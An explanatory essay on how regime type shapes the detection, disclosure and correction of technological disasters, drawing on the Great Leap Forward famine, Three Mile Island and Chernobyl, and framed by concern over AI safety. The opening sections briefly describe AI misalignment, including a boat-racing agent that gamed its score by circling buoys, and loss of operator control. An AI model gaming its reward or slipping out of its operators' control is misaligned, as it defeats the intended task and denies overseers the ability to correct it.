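# How democracies and one-party states handle catastrophic technological failures

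## The question and the arguments on each side

Political scientists, economists and sociologists have long asked how a country's political system affects its handling of dangerous technology. Reactors have melted down, chemical plants have leaked poison gas and new diseases have spread under both democracies and one-party states. These cases differed in how soon anyone noticed the danger, who learned of it, and what the government did next.

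Artificial intelligence (AI) has renewed interest in the question because the two leading countries in the field, the United States and China, have opposite political systems. Well before an AI system does serious harm, it may show signs of pursuing aims its developers did not intend. If such signs appear in either country, people everywhere have a stake in whether that state notices them, admits them and acts. Many observers expect China to do worse. In an interview with AI2050, a fellowship programme for AI researchers, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explained the argument that the danger of AI accidents is greatest there. Technology in a developing country may outpace regulation, and China lacks the free press and democratic institutions that might expose a hidden safety violation. Ding is not convinced, because China has built a remarkable safety record in civil aviation and nuclear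 power.

### Terms

Regime type is the way a state's rulers gain and keep power. In a competitive democracy, rulers can lose power in an election. In a one-party state, a single party holds power by law or force and controls the press, the courts and promotions. Much of the research deals with autocracies, or authoritarian states, a wider class that also includes monarchies, military regimes and personal dictatorships.

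A warning sign is an event or finding before a disaster that shows the danger to someone able to understand it. Detection happens when someone inside or outside the system recognises that danger. Disclosure means passing that knowledge upward to superiors or outward to the public, other operators and other countries. One can happen without the other. The sociologist Charles Perrow gives an American example in *Normal Accidents* (1999). United Airlines had a reporting programme that had alerted its pilots to a hazard on a route in Virginia. TWA had no such programme, and one of its flights crashed into a mountaintop there in 1974. Correction means reducing the danger, either before a disaster or afterwards so that it does not recur.

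Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Ding gives the example of a system that OpenAI trained to collect points in a boat-racing game, which learned to score by repeatedly crashing into the same three buoys. The boat harmed nobody. Warning signs are typically harmless in this way, which makes them easy to study but also easy to ignore. Loss of control is the more serious case, in which operators can no longer stop or reverse what a system does.

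### The case for democracies

In a democracy, bad news can reach the people who can act on it in several ways that don't require the permission of the country's leaders. Reporters can publish what officials would rather hide, and opposition parties have a strong incentive to repeat it. Courts can force a company to hand over documents, an independent regulator can shut a plant against a minister's wishes, and whistleblower laws give some protection to engineers who speak up.

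The economist Amartya Sen observed in *Freedom Favors Development* (1996) that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a country with a democratic government and a relatively free press. He offered two reasons. First, famines do not kill rulers, so rulers who face no elections and no critics suffer no consequences for failing to prevent one. Second, newspapers provide early warning by reporting the first effects of a drought or flood, including facts that embarrass the government.

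Sen's evidence includes poor democracies, which makes it harder to attribute the pattern to wealth. The Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, killed between 2 and 3 million people. India has had severe crop failures since independence, but no substantial famine. Botswana and Zimbabwe avoided famine even though their food production fell by 17 and 38 percent respectively between 1979–81 and 1983–84, while Sudan and Ethiopia had famines with declines of only 11 or 12 percent. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), Sen extended the argument to economic and social disasters in general.

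Critics have questioned both Sen's rule and its terms. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, tested it against the Bihar famine of 1966–67, in democratic India. A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), raised the case of Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe, a despotism that held elections in which an opposition party won seats. Whether such a country can be a counterexample depends on how one defines democracy, and anyone who chooses the definition after seeing which countries starved has made the rule true by definition.

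Sen's own qualification of the famine argument matters more for technology. Sen wrote that democracies have done best at "preventing disasters that are easy to understand", and India's success against famine did not extend to chronic hunger or illiteracy. Most newspaper readers can understand a photograph of a starving child but not a flaw in a reactor's shutdown system or an odd result in a test of an AI model, and often only the operator's own staff know of such problems. The famine argument is therefore a better reason to expect democracies to respond after a technology has visibly hurt people than to expect them to catch the warning signs. Consistent with this, Roush (1994) found in *Catastrophe and Control* that five technological disasters, including the Bhopal gas leak in India and the Three Mile Island reactor accident in Pennsylvania, exposed hidden technical and organisational facts,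 which citizens then used to press for safety improvements.

### The authoritarian information problem

Subordinates who fear punishment tend to hide bad news from their rulers, who then make decisions based on false reports. An unusually well-documented case of this authoritarian information problem is China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming that Mao Zedong launched in 1958. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016), a preliminary draft, traces the problem stage by stage.

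Exaggerated harvest reports in China began with decisions about who was promoted. In early 1958 Mao attacked senior colleagues who had urged caution, and he continued until they confessed to error. Cautious provincial leaders lost their posts, while enthusiasts rose. Local officials could see which reports would help their careers. On June 8 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield equal to about 15 tonnes per hectare. By late September Qinghai province claimed about 64 tonnes, and a rice claim in Guangdong had reached 450. All twenty-two provinces for which Fan and colleagues give figures overstated their 1958 grain output, Jilin by 13 percent and Shandong by 308 percent.

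Beijing had no other source to check the reports against. The government had closed the private grain markets, so prices did not reflect scarcity. The press printed claims of miraculous harvests, and local officials staged the inspection tours. Central leaders began to worry about what to do with the supposed surplus. In 1959 they cut the area sown with grain from 128 to 116 million hectares, took ten percent more grain from the countryside and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. More than 4 million people died of hunger that year and more than 10 million the next. Deaths fell to about 2 million in 1961, once national relief began.

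Fan and colleagues' comparison of two flows of grain shows that provincial officials knew how bad the famine was, while Beijing acted as if it did not. Beijing decided how much grain each province had to send away, and until 1961 it took no account of how badly a province was starving. Provincial officials decided how much grain to sell back to their own peasants, and by 1959 they were selling back more where the famine was worse.

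The sources conflict on whether the Chinese state was unaware of the famine or knew and failed to act. The political scientist David Stasavage (2020), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and Emergency Threats*, writes that it knew and did nothing. Senior party members argued fiercely over the early signals, notably at a conference in Lushan in 1959, and Mao's main critic there, Peng Dehuai, afterwards lost every party post. A government that knew of the famine but put exports and cities first would have moved grain in much the same way as one that did not know. Both accounts are probably partly right, since a ruler who purges someone for a true report teaches everyone else to send false ones. A formal model in the working paper *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine* describes a similar spiral, in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, who then appoints for loyalty over competence,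 making bad decisions more likely. Mao conceded part of the point in 1962, when he told 7,000 party officials, in a passage Sen quotes, that without democracy "you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

Rulers know about the problem and try to get around it. Some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, or set up petition systems. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, doubted that AI would solve the problem, and Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, reports a test of the idea by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang used 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo and a Chinese company's model for spotting politically sensitive text. Adding more Weibo posts barely improved the model, because years of self-censorship had made them a poor guide to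 opinion. Adding uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it a good deal. The test concerned political opinion. Instrument readings from a plant are harder to distort, though the people who pass them on face the same incentives.

Those incentives exist in any hierarchy where a superior controls careers. Fan and colleagues themselves mention Lehman Brothers, the American bank whose chief executive fired two dissenting chief risk managers shortly before it collapsed in 2008. A democracy adds people outside the hierarchy who can ask questions, and how useful they are depends on how much they can learn about what happens inside a company or ministry. Nygård and Dahl (2019), in *What "Chernobyl" Teaches Us About the Superiority of Democracy*, go further and argue that authoritarian government made the Chernobyl reactor disaster unavoidable, which is a large conclusion to draw from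 one accident.

### The case for concentrated authority

Recognising a danger achieves little unless someone can order people to stop. A ruling party that controls the courts and the provinces can close an industry or seal off a city overnight, because neither lawsuits nor governors can block it. Stasavage sees a trade-off, since the same central power that lets an autocracy act fast also lets it suppress the news and ignore the problem. Emergencies are hard to hide in a democracy, but authority is spread so widely that the response may come late.

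Stasavage finds the same pattern in medieval China and Europe. When drought ruined the rice crop in the Yangtze valley in 1012, the emperor Zhenzong obtained thirty thousand bushels of a quick-ripening, drought-resistant rice and sent it to the affected areas with officials who taught farmers to grow it. When rain destroyed harvests across western Europe from 1315, Edward II of England tried to limit prices and grain exports, but barons and localities set their own policies and grain merchants largely did as they pleased. Central power in China could just as easily make a famine worse, as in 862, when the emperor Yizong kept requisitioning food from two starving provinces to feed his armies.

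The comparison is imperfect because England lacked both an autocrat and a civil service. Edward commanded only a few dozen officials. Stasavage allows for this by treating state capacity, a government's practical ability to carry out its decisions, separately, and expects an autocracy without it to do worst of all. He advises democracies to build the capacity for prevention in advance, but warns that voters seem to reward disaster relief and overlook prevention.

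Democracies are also vulnerable to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it should supervise. Perrow (2011), in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents*, recounts how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sharply increased its plant inspections after some embarrassing near-misses. Senator Pete Domenici, who had received large donations from the industry, threatened to halve the agency's budget, and the inspections fell again. Incompetence can do similar damage. After a leak at Union Carbide's Bhopal plant killed thousands in December 1984, federal inspectors found no problems at another of the company's plants, in West Virginia. Nine months later that plant leaked gas, and about 135 people went to hospital.

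Private companies can also withhold information about accidents in countries with a free press. While researching *Normal Accidents*, Perrow found American chemical companies so unwilling to discuss their accidents that many of the book's cases came from Europe. Disclosure to the public can also conflict with disclosure to other operators, who are often the ones able to make the correction. Ding found that international industry associations in nuclear power and aviation get firms to share incident reports by keeping them confidential, since the operators of a poorly performing plant are more willing to show its data to their peers than to newspapers.

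### Accidents under any government

Perrow argues more broadly that some technologies will fail whoever governs. His theory, which grew out of a paper on Three Mile Island, rests on two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see in time. It has tight coupling when processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so that nobody can pause them or isolate the failed part. In a system with both properties, small faults will sooner or later combine and spread. Perrow calls the result a "normal accident" because the design makes it inevitable, though such accidents may be very rare.

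One of Perrow's examples is the *Dauntless Colocotronis*, a tanker that scraped a wreck that some charts of the Mississippi showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and passed through a shaft seal into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The crew then sprayed the fire with water, which spread it.

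Researchers of the rival high-reliability school reply that training, backup equipment and constant attention to small errors can keep such systems safe. Perrow answers that each backup adds complexity, which creates new ways to fail. If Perrow is right, regime type cannot determine whether a complex, tightly coupled system ever fails. It can still affect how many of these systems a country builds, how close to cities it builds them, and whether operators at one plant learn from a small failure at another.

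Perrow also defined normal accidents more narrowly than some readers have. Roush applies the theory to Chernobyl, but Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, because he holds that a normal accident requires everyone to have tried hard to be safe. Perrow (2011) had earlier cited Fukushima as the kind of cascading disaster that normal accidents produce. Between the two papers, the plant's owner, TEPCO, admitted that it had chosen to ignore warnings of the earthquake and tsunami danger, which shows that an accident can seem unforeseeable until such warnings are disclosed.

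### Two cautions about comparing records

Concealed failures are missing from the record, so a count of known accidents makes secretive states look safer than they are. According to a book passage quoted in *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, at least thirteen serious power-reactor accidents took place in the Soviet Union before Chernobyl without the public or the outside world learning of them. Foreign scholars discovered the scale of China's famine only after Beijing released population data in the late 1970s, and many had until then praised the government for avoiding one. A collection of famous cases can instead make secretive states look worse than they are, because historians can study only the cover-ups that failed, and a one-party state may leave no public trace of a fault it quietly found and fixed.

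Countries with different regimes also differ in many other ways. Rich states can pay for inspectors and spare parts, and as the sociologist Mauro Guillen told Knowledge at Wharton, democracy and state capacity do not always go together. Bhopal happened in a poor democracy. Ownership matters too. Perrow judged Europe's mostly state-run nuclear plants safer than the private ones in the United States and Japan, which is a difference among democracies. Military programmes keep secrets under any kind of government, and reactor accidents, virus outbreaks and coal mine disasters come with very different amounts of warning. Comparisons are most informative when they hold some of these factors fixed, as Sen did by comparing India before and after 1947. But India gained independence and democracy together, so either could have contributed to the end of famine.

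## Three Mile Island, 1979

The most serious accident in American commercial nuclear power involved a fault that had occurred at another American plant eighteen months earlier. Several engineers had understood the danger, but the operators at Three Mile Island never heard about it. This happened in conditions that should favour a democracy. Pennsylvania in 1979 had a free press and elected officials who wanted answers. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), was independent, since Congress had separated regulation from the promotion of nuclear power a few years before.

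### The accident

A reactor like the one at Three Mile Island heats water in a closed loop of pipes, under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. This loop passes its heat to a second one, which makes steam to drive a turbine. The water in the first loop also keeps the uranium fuel from melting. It must keep cooling the fuel after the reactor shuts down, because radioactive decay still produces heat.

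At about 4 a.m. on Wednesday, March 28, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped. As the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, the turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, pressure rose in the first loop, and a relief valve opened to let off steam. The valve should have closed when the pressure dropped, but it stuck open and the cooling water began to escape.

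A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving an electrical signal to open. When the light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but it was still open. The reactor vessel had no water gauge because it was always full in normal operation. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the loop, with a cushion of steam above its water. The open valve was at the top of this tank, so water surged up into it, and the gauge read high while the reactor was losing water.

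Emergency pumps had started automatically. Within about five minutes the operators cut back their flow, because the pressurizer seemed about to fill. They had been trained not to let it fill, since a loop with no steam cushion can have violent pressure swings. Later they switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water level then fell and exposed the fuel. At about 6:20 a.m. a supervisor from the next shift had a backup valve closed, which stopped the leak, but the fuel was already badly overheated.

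*Critical underlying factors in three major nuclear accidents*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, estimates that about a third of the fuel melted. Other estimates, based on inspections of the debris, are nearer half. For years nobody knew how much had melted. People first entered the reactor building in July 1980, and crews did not lift the lid off the reactor vessel until July 1984. Both the vessel and the concrete building around it had held.

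### The warning from Davis-Besse

Perrow built his theory of normal accidents on this chain of small failures, which had happened before. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that relief valves of this kind had failed eleven times before, nine times by sticking open. One of those failures happened on September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, describes an event that began almost exactly as the Three Mile Island accident did. The pumps feeding the second loop failed, the relief valve stuck open, and the crew cut back the emergency water. After about twenty minutes, Derivan worked out what was wrong and had the backup valve closed. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full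 power, so its fuel was producing little heat and was not damaged.

Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, sent colleagues a memo on November 1, 1977, suggesting that the company warn its customers about cutting off emergency water too early. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, the memo had no effect because Kelly worked in engineering, while a different department, Nuclear Services, wrote the operating procedures and trained the operators. Frank Walters of Nuclear Services replied that the Davis-Besse crew had done the right thing, since everything had turned out well. Devanney attributes the reply to a turf war.

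Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, made the next attempt. On February 9, 1978, he wrote in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection* that it was "mandatory that full injection flow be maintained" until the pumps could make up for the reactor's heat. He also warned that the same event at full power might well have exposed and damaged the fuel. A week later he sent a revised rule for when operators could safely reduce the flow, and believed the matter settled. Nuclear Services still worried that leaving the pumps on would fill the pressurizer, the same worry that later led the crew at Three Mile Island to turn them down. In August its manager, Don Hallman, asked another manager to resolve the question, but that manager treated the request as routine. By the following March, the company had sent no instruction to customers.

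The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company and Babcock & Wilcox customer, had found the problem independently. One of its engineers, Carlyle Michelson, calculated that after a small leak the pressurizer could look full while the reactor ran short of water. His analysis reached Babcock & Wilcox in the spring of 1978. A draft had already reached the NRC, where it led to an internal note to the staff who reviewed new reactors, but nobody sent the note to operating plants.

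James Creswell, an NRC inspector based near Chicago, came closest to bringing the issue to the NRC's leadership. An NRC list of papers from the winter of 1978 includes a December 15 memo from Creswell to a colleague, J. F. Streeter, along with letters and memos by staff of Babcock & Wilcox and of Toledo Edison, which owned Davis-Besse. It also lists a report that Dunn co-wrote on a different question, the effect of water levels in the steam generators. Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC were evidently in frequent contact, yet Dunn's own warning had still not left the company. Creswell eventually bypassed the usual chain of command and met two of the five NRC commissioners on March 22, 1979, six days before the accident.

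These engineers and inspectors put their warnings in writing, plainly and more than once, and do not seem to have held back out of fear, as Chinese officials did during the Great Leap Forward. Their warnings stalled because the Davis-Besse event had ended harmlessly and because those who understood the danger had no authority over the instructions to operators. The regulator's priorities made this worse. According to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the rules then focused on large accidents and neglected the danger from minor equipment failures.

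Extensive outside scrutiny did not make up for this. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson, 2022) describes public hearings on emergency cooling that began in 1972 and ran for eighteen months. Three states and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups took part, and the testimony filled more than 20,000 pages. The hearings led to stricter standards for the cooling equipment, and the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island did work, but the operators turned them down.

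Newspapers reported the story only after the accident, when two articles said that the manufacturer's own analyses might have prevented it if operators had received them in time. A memo on the NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* answers a question put to the agency's staff that July, after the articles appeared.

### What the public heard

Plant staff declared an emergency because of radiation alarms shortly before 7 a.m., nearly three hours after the valve stuck. The plant's operator, Metropolitan Edison, notified the state's emergency agency at about 7:00. Its first call to the NRC's regional office reached an answering service, and the staff there did not learn of the accident until about 7:45.

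The first public report came from WKBO, a music station in nearby Harrisburg. Its traffic reporter noticed that police and firefighters were mobilising, and its news director telephoned the plant. The switchboard put the call through to the control room, where someone said they could not talk because they had a problem. WKBO broadcast the story at 8:25, and the Associated Press sent it across the country soon after 9:00.

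Much of what people heard next was wrong. Metropolitan Edison assured the state that the plant was under control. At a press conference just before 11 a.m., Lieutenant Governor William Scranton repeated this and said the public was in no danger. A state engineer there mentioned that monitors had detected some radioactivity. Scranton then learned that the company had been venting radioactive steam without telling the state. At 4:30 p.m. he told reporters the situation was more complex than the company had led the state to believe.

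It is hard to say how much of the company's reassurance was concealment. Some instruments in the reactor had shown temperatures above 2,000 degrees Fahrenheit that morning, but staff doubted the readings. Early in the afternoon, hydrogen from the reaction of overheated fuel casings with steam burned inside the building and caused a sharp jump in pressure. Most of those in charge took at least another day to understand what this meant. In 1981, NRC investigators concluded that managers had not deliberately withheld information, but a congressional staff report concluded that they had.

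On Thursday the crisis seemed to be ending. In the history *Three Mile Island* (2004), the chapter on that day is titled "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site", an assurance from an NRC official, and the chapter on Friday is titled "Going to Hell in a Handbasket".

On Friday morning operators released some gas, and a helicopter directly above the plant's stack measured 1,200 millirem an hour. A chest X-ray gives about 6 millirem. By coincidence, NRC staff at headquarters had just calculated the same figure for a possible dose at ground level. They took the reading as confirmation and recommended an evacuation, but the state's radiation experts disagreed. Governor Richard Thornburgh first told people within ten miles to stay indoors. At about 12:30 p.m., after speaking to the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, he advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About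 144,000 people left the area, far more than the advice covered. The NRC soon published transcripts of the commissioners' closed meetings, in which Hendrie compared himself and the governor to blind men staggering around making decisions.

A second scare came over the weekend, when NRC staff in Washington calculated that oxygen might be building up in a hydrogen bubble at the top of the reactor vessel and could cause an explosion. The Associated Press reported the danger on Saturday evening. Harold Denton, the NRC official whom President Jimmy Carter had sent to the plant, told reporters that there was no immediate risk. The calculation was wrong, because surplus hydrogen in the water combines with oxygen before the oxygen can build up. Outside experts confirmed this on Sunday, the day Carter toured the plant. The NRC announced that the bubble was shrinking but took longer to admit its error.

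Competing sources exposed the company's false reassurances within a day. They also spread two false alarms from the regulator, and local people could not tell which reports to believe.

### Radiation and health

The roughly 2 million people around the plant received an average dose of about 1 millirem, according to the NRC. They receive 100 to 125 millirem a year from natural radiation in the area. The highest dose to anyone at the edge of the site would have been less than 100 millirem.

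In *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry lobby, counts more than a dozen epidemiological studies of the accident. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh found that the release had negligible effects on physical health. The epidemiologist Steve Wing reanalysed the Columbia data in 1997 and argued instead that lung cancer and leukaemia had risen more where the plume had passed. Such an increase would require much larger doses than the official estimates. Those estimates rest partly on reconstruction because some monitors went off their scale during the accident, but thousands of samples of air, water, milk and soil contained only very low levels of radioactive material from the plant. The presidential commission concluded that the main health effect was mental distress.

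### What changed

Carter appointed that commission two weeks after the accident. Its twelve members, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College, included a resident of Middletown, the town nearest the plant. The Kemeny Commission questioned the Babcock & Wilcox engineers under oath and put their memos on the public record. In October 1979, after six months' work, it reported that the operators' mistakes had followed from poor training, confusing procedures and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It also criticised the NRC severely and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter and Congress kept the commissioners but gave the chairman more power. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader thought the report far too soft. In *Assesment of J. Kemeny's Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, he complained that the commission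 had carefully avoided clear answers, and noted that the nuclear industry was relieved.

Many of the changes that followed corrected specific failures of 1979. The NRC required plants to notify it of significant events immediately and opened an operations centre staffed around the clock, so that calls would no longer reach an answering service. It placed at least two resident inspectors at every plant, expanding a programme that began before the accident. Companies improved their instruments and retrained their operators. The NRC also set up a panel of citizens, scientists and officials, which met from 1980 to 1993 to advise on the clean-up.

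The industry's own response dealt more directly with the lost warnings. In 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant and circulates reports of incidents to all the others. A report of a fault like the one at Davis-Besse would now reach every operator of a similar reactor. INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential, but the companies' chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance costs. The companies had a strong motive to watch one another, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. After Chernobyl, operators set up a similar worldwide body.

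By the industry's own figures, a typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, the fleet's output rose from less than 60 percent of its maximum to about 90 percent. It is difficult to say how much the reforms contributed to these improvements. Shutdowns are expensive, so companies would have tried to reduce them anyway, and their staff were gaining experience. The fall in shutdowns is also only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown, because meltdowns are too rare to show a trend.

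Regulation began to tighten before the accident. Benson dates the turning point to about 1970, when citizens' groups, state governments and the courts began to break up a comfortable relationship between the power companies, their regulator and a friendly committee of Congress. In 1971 a federal court ruled for opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, who had accused the regulator of neglecting environmental law. Operating licence reviews averaged 21 months for reactors licensed before the ruling and 46 months for those under review at the time. Benson compared the later records of American reactors, allowing for their age and design, and found that a 1 percent longer review was associated with 0.4 percent fewer reported safety incidents. This suggests that outside pressure made plants safer, although Benson notes that the data cannot prove cause and effect.

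### Falsified tests and a corroded reactor

The accident also led to the discovery that operators at Three Mile Island had been falsifying leak tests. The plant's licence required regular tests for leaks of cooling water. If more than one gallon a minute was escaping from an unknown source, the operators had to fix the leak or shut the reactor down. In the months before the accident, operators had thrown away bad results and repeated the tests until they got a good one. Some added water or hydrogen to a tank during the test to distort the reading. Harold Hartman, a former control room operator, told NRC investigators about the practice in 1979. A federal grand jury indicted Metropolitan Edison in 1983, and the next year the company pleaded guilty to one charge and did not contest six others. It paid a $45,000 fine and gave $1 million for emergency planning.

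Existing steam leaks probably made the accident harder to recognise. Steam seeping through valves at the top of the pressurizer had kept a drain pipe hot for months. On the morning of the accident the pipe was much hotter, and the operators should have realised from this that the relief valve was open, but they attributed the heat to the usual leak.

The reforms faced a severe test at Davis-Besse, the plant where the first warning had arisen. In 2001 the NRC was concerned about cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group, inspectors had found such cracks at every other American plant of the same type. The NRC prepared an order to shut Davis-Besse for inspection by December 31, but the owner, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the agency let the reactor run until February 16, 2002.

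In March workers found that acid in the leaking coolant had eaten a football-sized hole through more than six inches of carbon steel in the lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a third of an inch thick to hold back the pressure. There had been signs for years. Rust particles had been clogging air filters inside the building, and staff had to replace them every few days. The Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, criticised the NRC's oversight in a report. NIRS argues in its summary of the report that the lining might have lasted only two more months, and that the result could have been far worse than Three Mile Island. A burst lining would not by itself have melted the fuel, since the emergency pumps are there to replace lost water. Even so, the NRC later put the added risk of core damage at about 6 in 1,000 for that year, which is very high for a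 reactor.

The Davis-Besse plant stayed shut for two years. In 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC, and juries later convicted two former plant workers of concealing information from the agency. The NRC's own inspector general had already found that the agency let the reactor keep running in large part to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

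## Chernobyl, 1986

On April 26, 1986, seven years after Three Mile Island, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. It was the worst accident in the history of nuclear power. The reactor exploded because of faults that its designers already knew about. As in the American case, engineers had described the danger in writing, but the operators on duty had never heard of it. The Soviet Union was a one-party state whose ministries designed, ran and inspected the reactors.

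### The reactor's two faults

Chernobyl had four reactors of a type called the RBMK, which only the Soviet Union built. The fullest account of their faults is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body linked to the United Nations. Specialists call the volume INSAG-7, after the advisory group that wrote it. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg.

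A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which neutrons from one splitting uranium atom split others. Slow neutrons do this best, so the core needs a material that slows them. At Three Mile Island the cooling water slowed the neutrons, and the chain reaction would have died away without it. In an RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, and the water's main effect was to absorb some of them. When the water boiled into steam, it absorbed fewer, so the power rose, which boiled more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, a void being a steam bubble.

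A new RBMK did not have this problem, because its core held extra absorbing material. Operators removed that material as the fuel aged, which got more energy out of each load of fuel but made the effect strong. The design documents still listed the effect as negative in normal running. The designers believed that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down, but calculations from 1980 onwards showed that its power would rise uncontrollably.

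The other fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons. Operators raise them to increase power and insert them all in an emergency. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging beneath the absorbing part. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water remained below the graphite, at the bottom of the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds, and as the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so power at the bottom of the core could rise before the absorbing part arrived.

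The effect was dangerous only when most of the rods were fully raised. The rules required the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but the operators thought this minimum was meant to keep the power even across a very large reactor. Nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown depended on it. The computer that calculated the equivalent number of rods stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result.

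### The test and the explosion

The accident began with a safety test. If the station lost outside power, diesel generators would take up to three minutes to restart the cooling pumps. The designers wanted the still-spinning turbine to run the pumps in the meantime. Reactor 4 had entered service in December 1983 without passing this test, and later attempts had failed.

Staff began reducing power early on April 25. That afternoon the grid controller in Kyiv asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at half power for another nine hours. A new shift took over at midnight with little preparation. At 12:28 a.m., while an operator was switching between control systems, the power fell almost to zero. Xenon, a gas that forms in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, was building up and holding the reaction back. The operators pulled out more control rods to compensate but reached only 200 megawatts of heat,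 when the plan called for at least 700. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, went ahead anyway. By then the equivalent of only about eight rods remained in the core. Nobody in the control room knew this, because engineers calculated the figure from magnetic tapes only after the accident.

At 1:23:04 the operators cut off steam to the turbine. For the next half-minute the instruments showed no need to act. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button, and the control rods began moving down into the core. The Shteynberg commission could not establish why the button was pressed. Three seconds later, alarms signalled a sharp rise in power. Fuel broke up, the fuel channels burst, and steam threw off the reactor's 2,000-tonne lid. Explosions destroyed the building, and the exposed core burned for more than a week.

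The RBMK had no containment building, the thick concrete shell that had held at Three Mile Island. Its core sat in a sealed compartment that could withstand the steam from two burst fuel channels, out of more than 1,600 in the reactor.

### Who knew beforehand

Most of the knowledge lay with the reactor's designers. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which also made nuclear weapons, was responsible for the design. An institute under Nikolai Dollezhal was the chief designer, and the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow was the scientific adviser. A different ministry, the Ministry of Energy, ran the Chernobyl station.

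On November 30, 1975, an accident at the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. The staff had been running the reactor with far fewer than 15 control rods in the core, as the Chernobyl crew later would. By May 1976, a commission of the design ministry understood that the reactor's own characteristics had caused the accident, and the Kurchatov Institute called for a faster emergency shutdown system. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in one channel, and the people who ran other RBMKs never learned the real cause.

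Physicists measured the rod effect in November and December 1983, while starting up a new reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and reactor 4 at Chernobyl. In a letter that December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that a fuller analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. In February 1984 the chief designer told every RBMK station that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully raise. Unlike Bert Dunn's memo, which never left Babcock & Wilcox, this warning reached the plants. But the designer never imposed the limit or rebuilt the rods, and the operating rules stayed the same. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nobody in Chernobyl's management replied to the designers' warning. Many specialists apparently thought that operators would never raise so many rods at once.

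Several things kept the knowledge from the operators. Correcting the faults would have made the reactors less economical. Secrecy about earlier accidents was routine, and Dyatlov later testified that nobody had told him of any at similar reactors. According to *Chernobyl Wasn't a Nuclear Disaster—It Was a Communist Disaster*, an opinion piece in the libertarian magazine Reason, in 1985 the energy minister, Anatoly Mayorets, banned news of the industry's harmful effects. *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session About Chernobyl* (1986) records that the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, complained that "they gagged" Dollezhal, the chief designer, after a debate in 1979 about building nuclear stations in populated areas.

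Inspectors should have caught the faults, because the design broke the Soviet Union's own safety rules. The Shteynberg commission listed nine articles of the 1974 nuclear safety regulations that the design violated. The designers had not declared any of them, and three state supervisory bodies approved the station's safety report. One of these bodies belonged to the ministry that had designed the reactor. Anatoly Aleksandrov, who headed both the Kurchatov Institute and the Academy of Sciences, had assured Gorbachev that an RBMK was safe enough to stand in Red Square.

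A smaller accident at Chernobyl's reactor 1 in September 1982 also taught the operators little. In *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986), a transcript of a meeting of the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's inquiry into the 1986 disaster, harshly criticizes the 1982 investigation. The Ministry of Energy removed the chief engineer and reprimanded the director but never found the cause. Punishing people without finding the cause gives managers a reason to hide the next accident.

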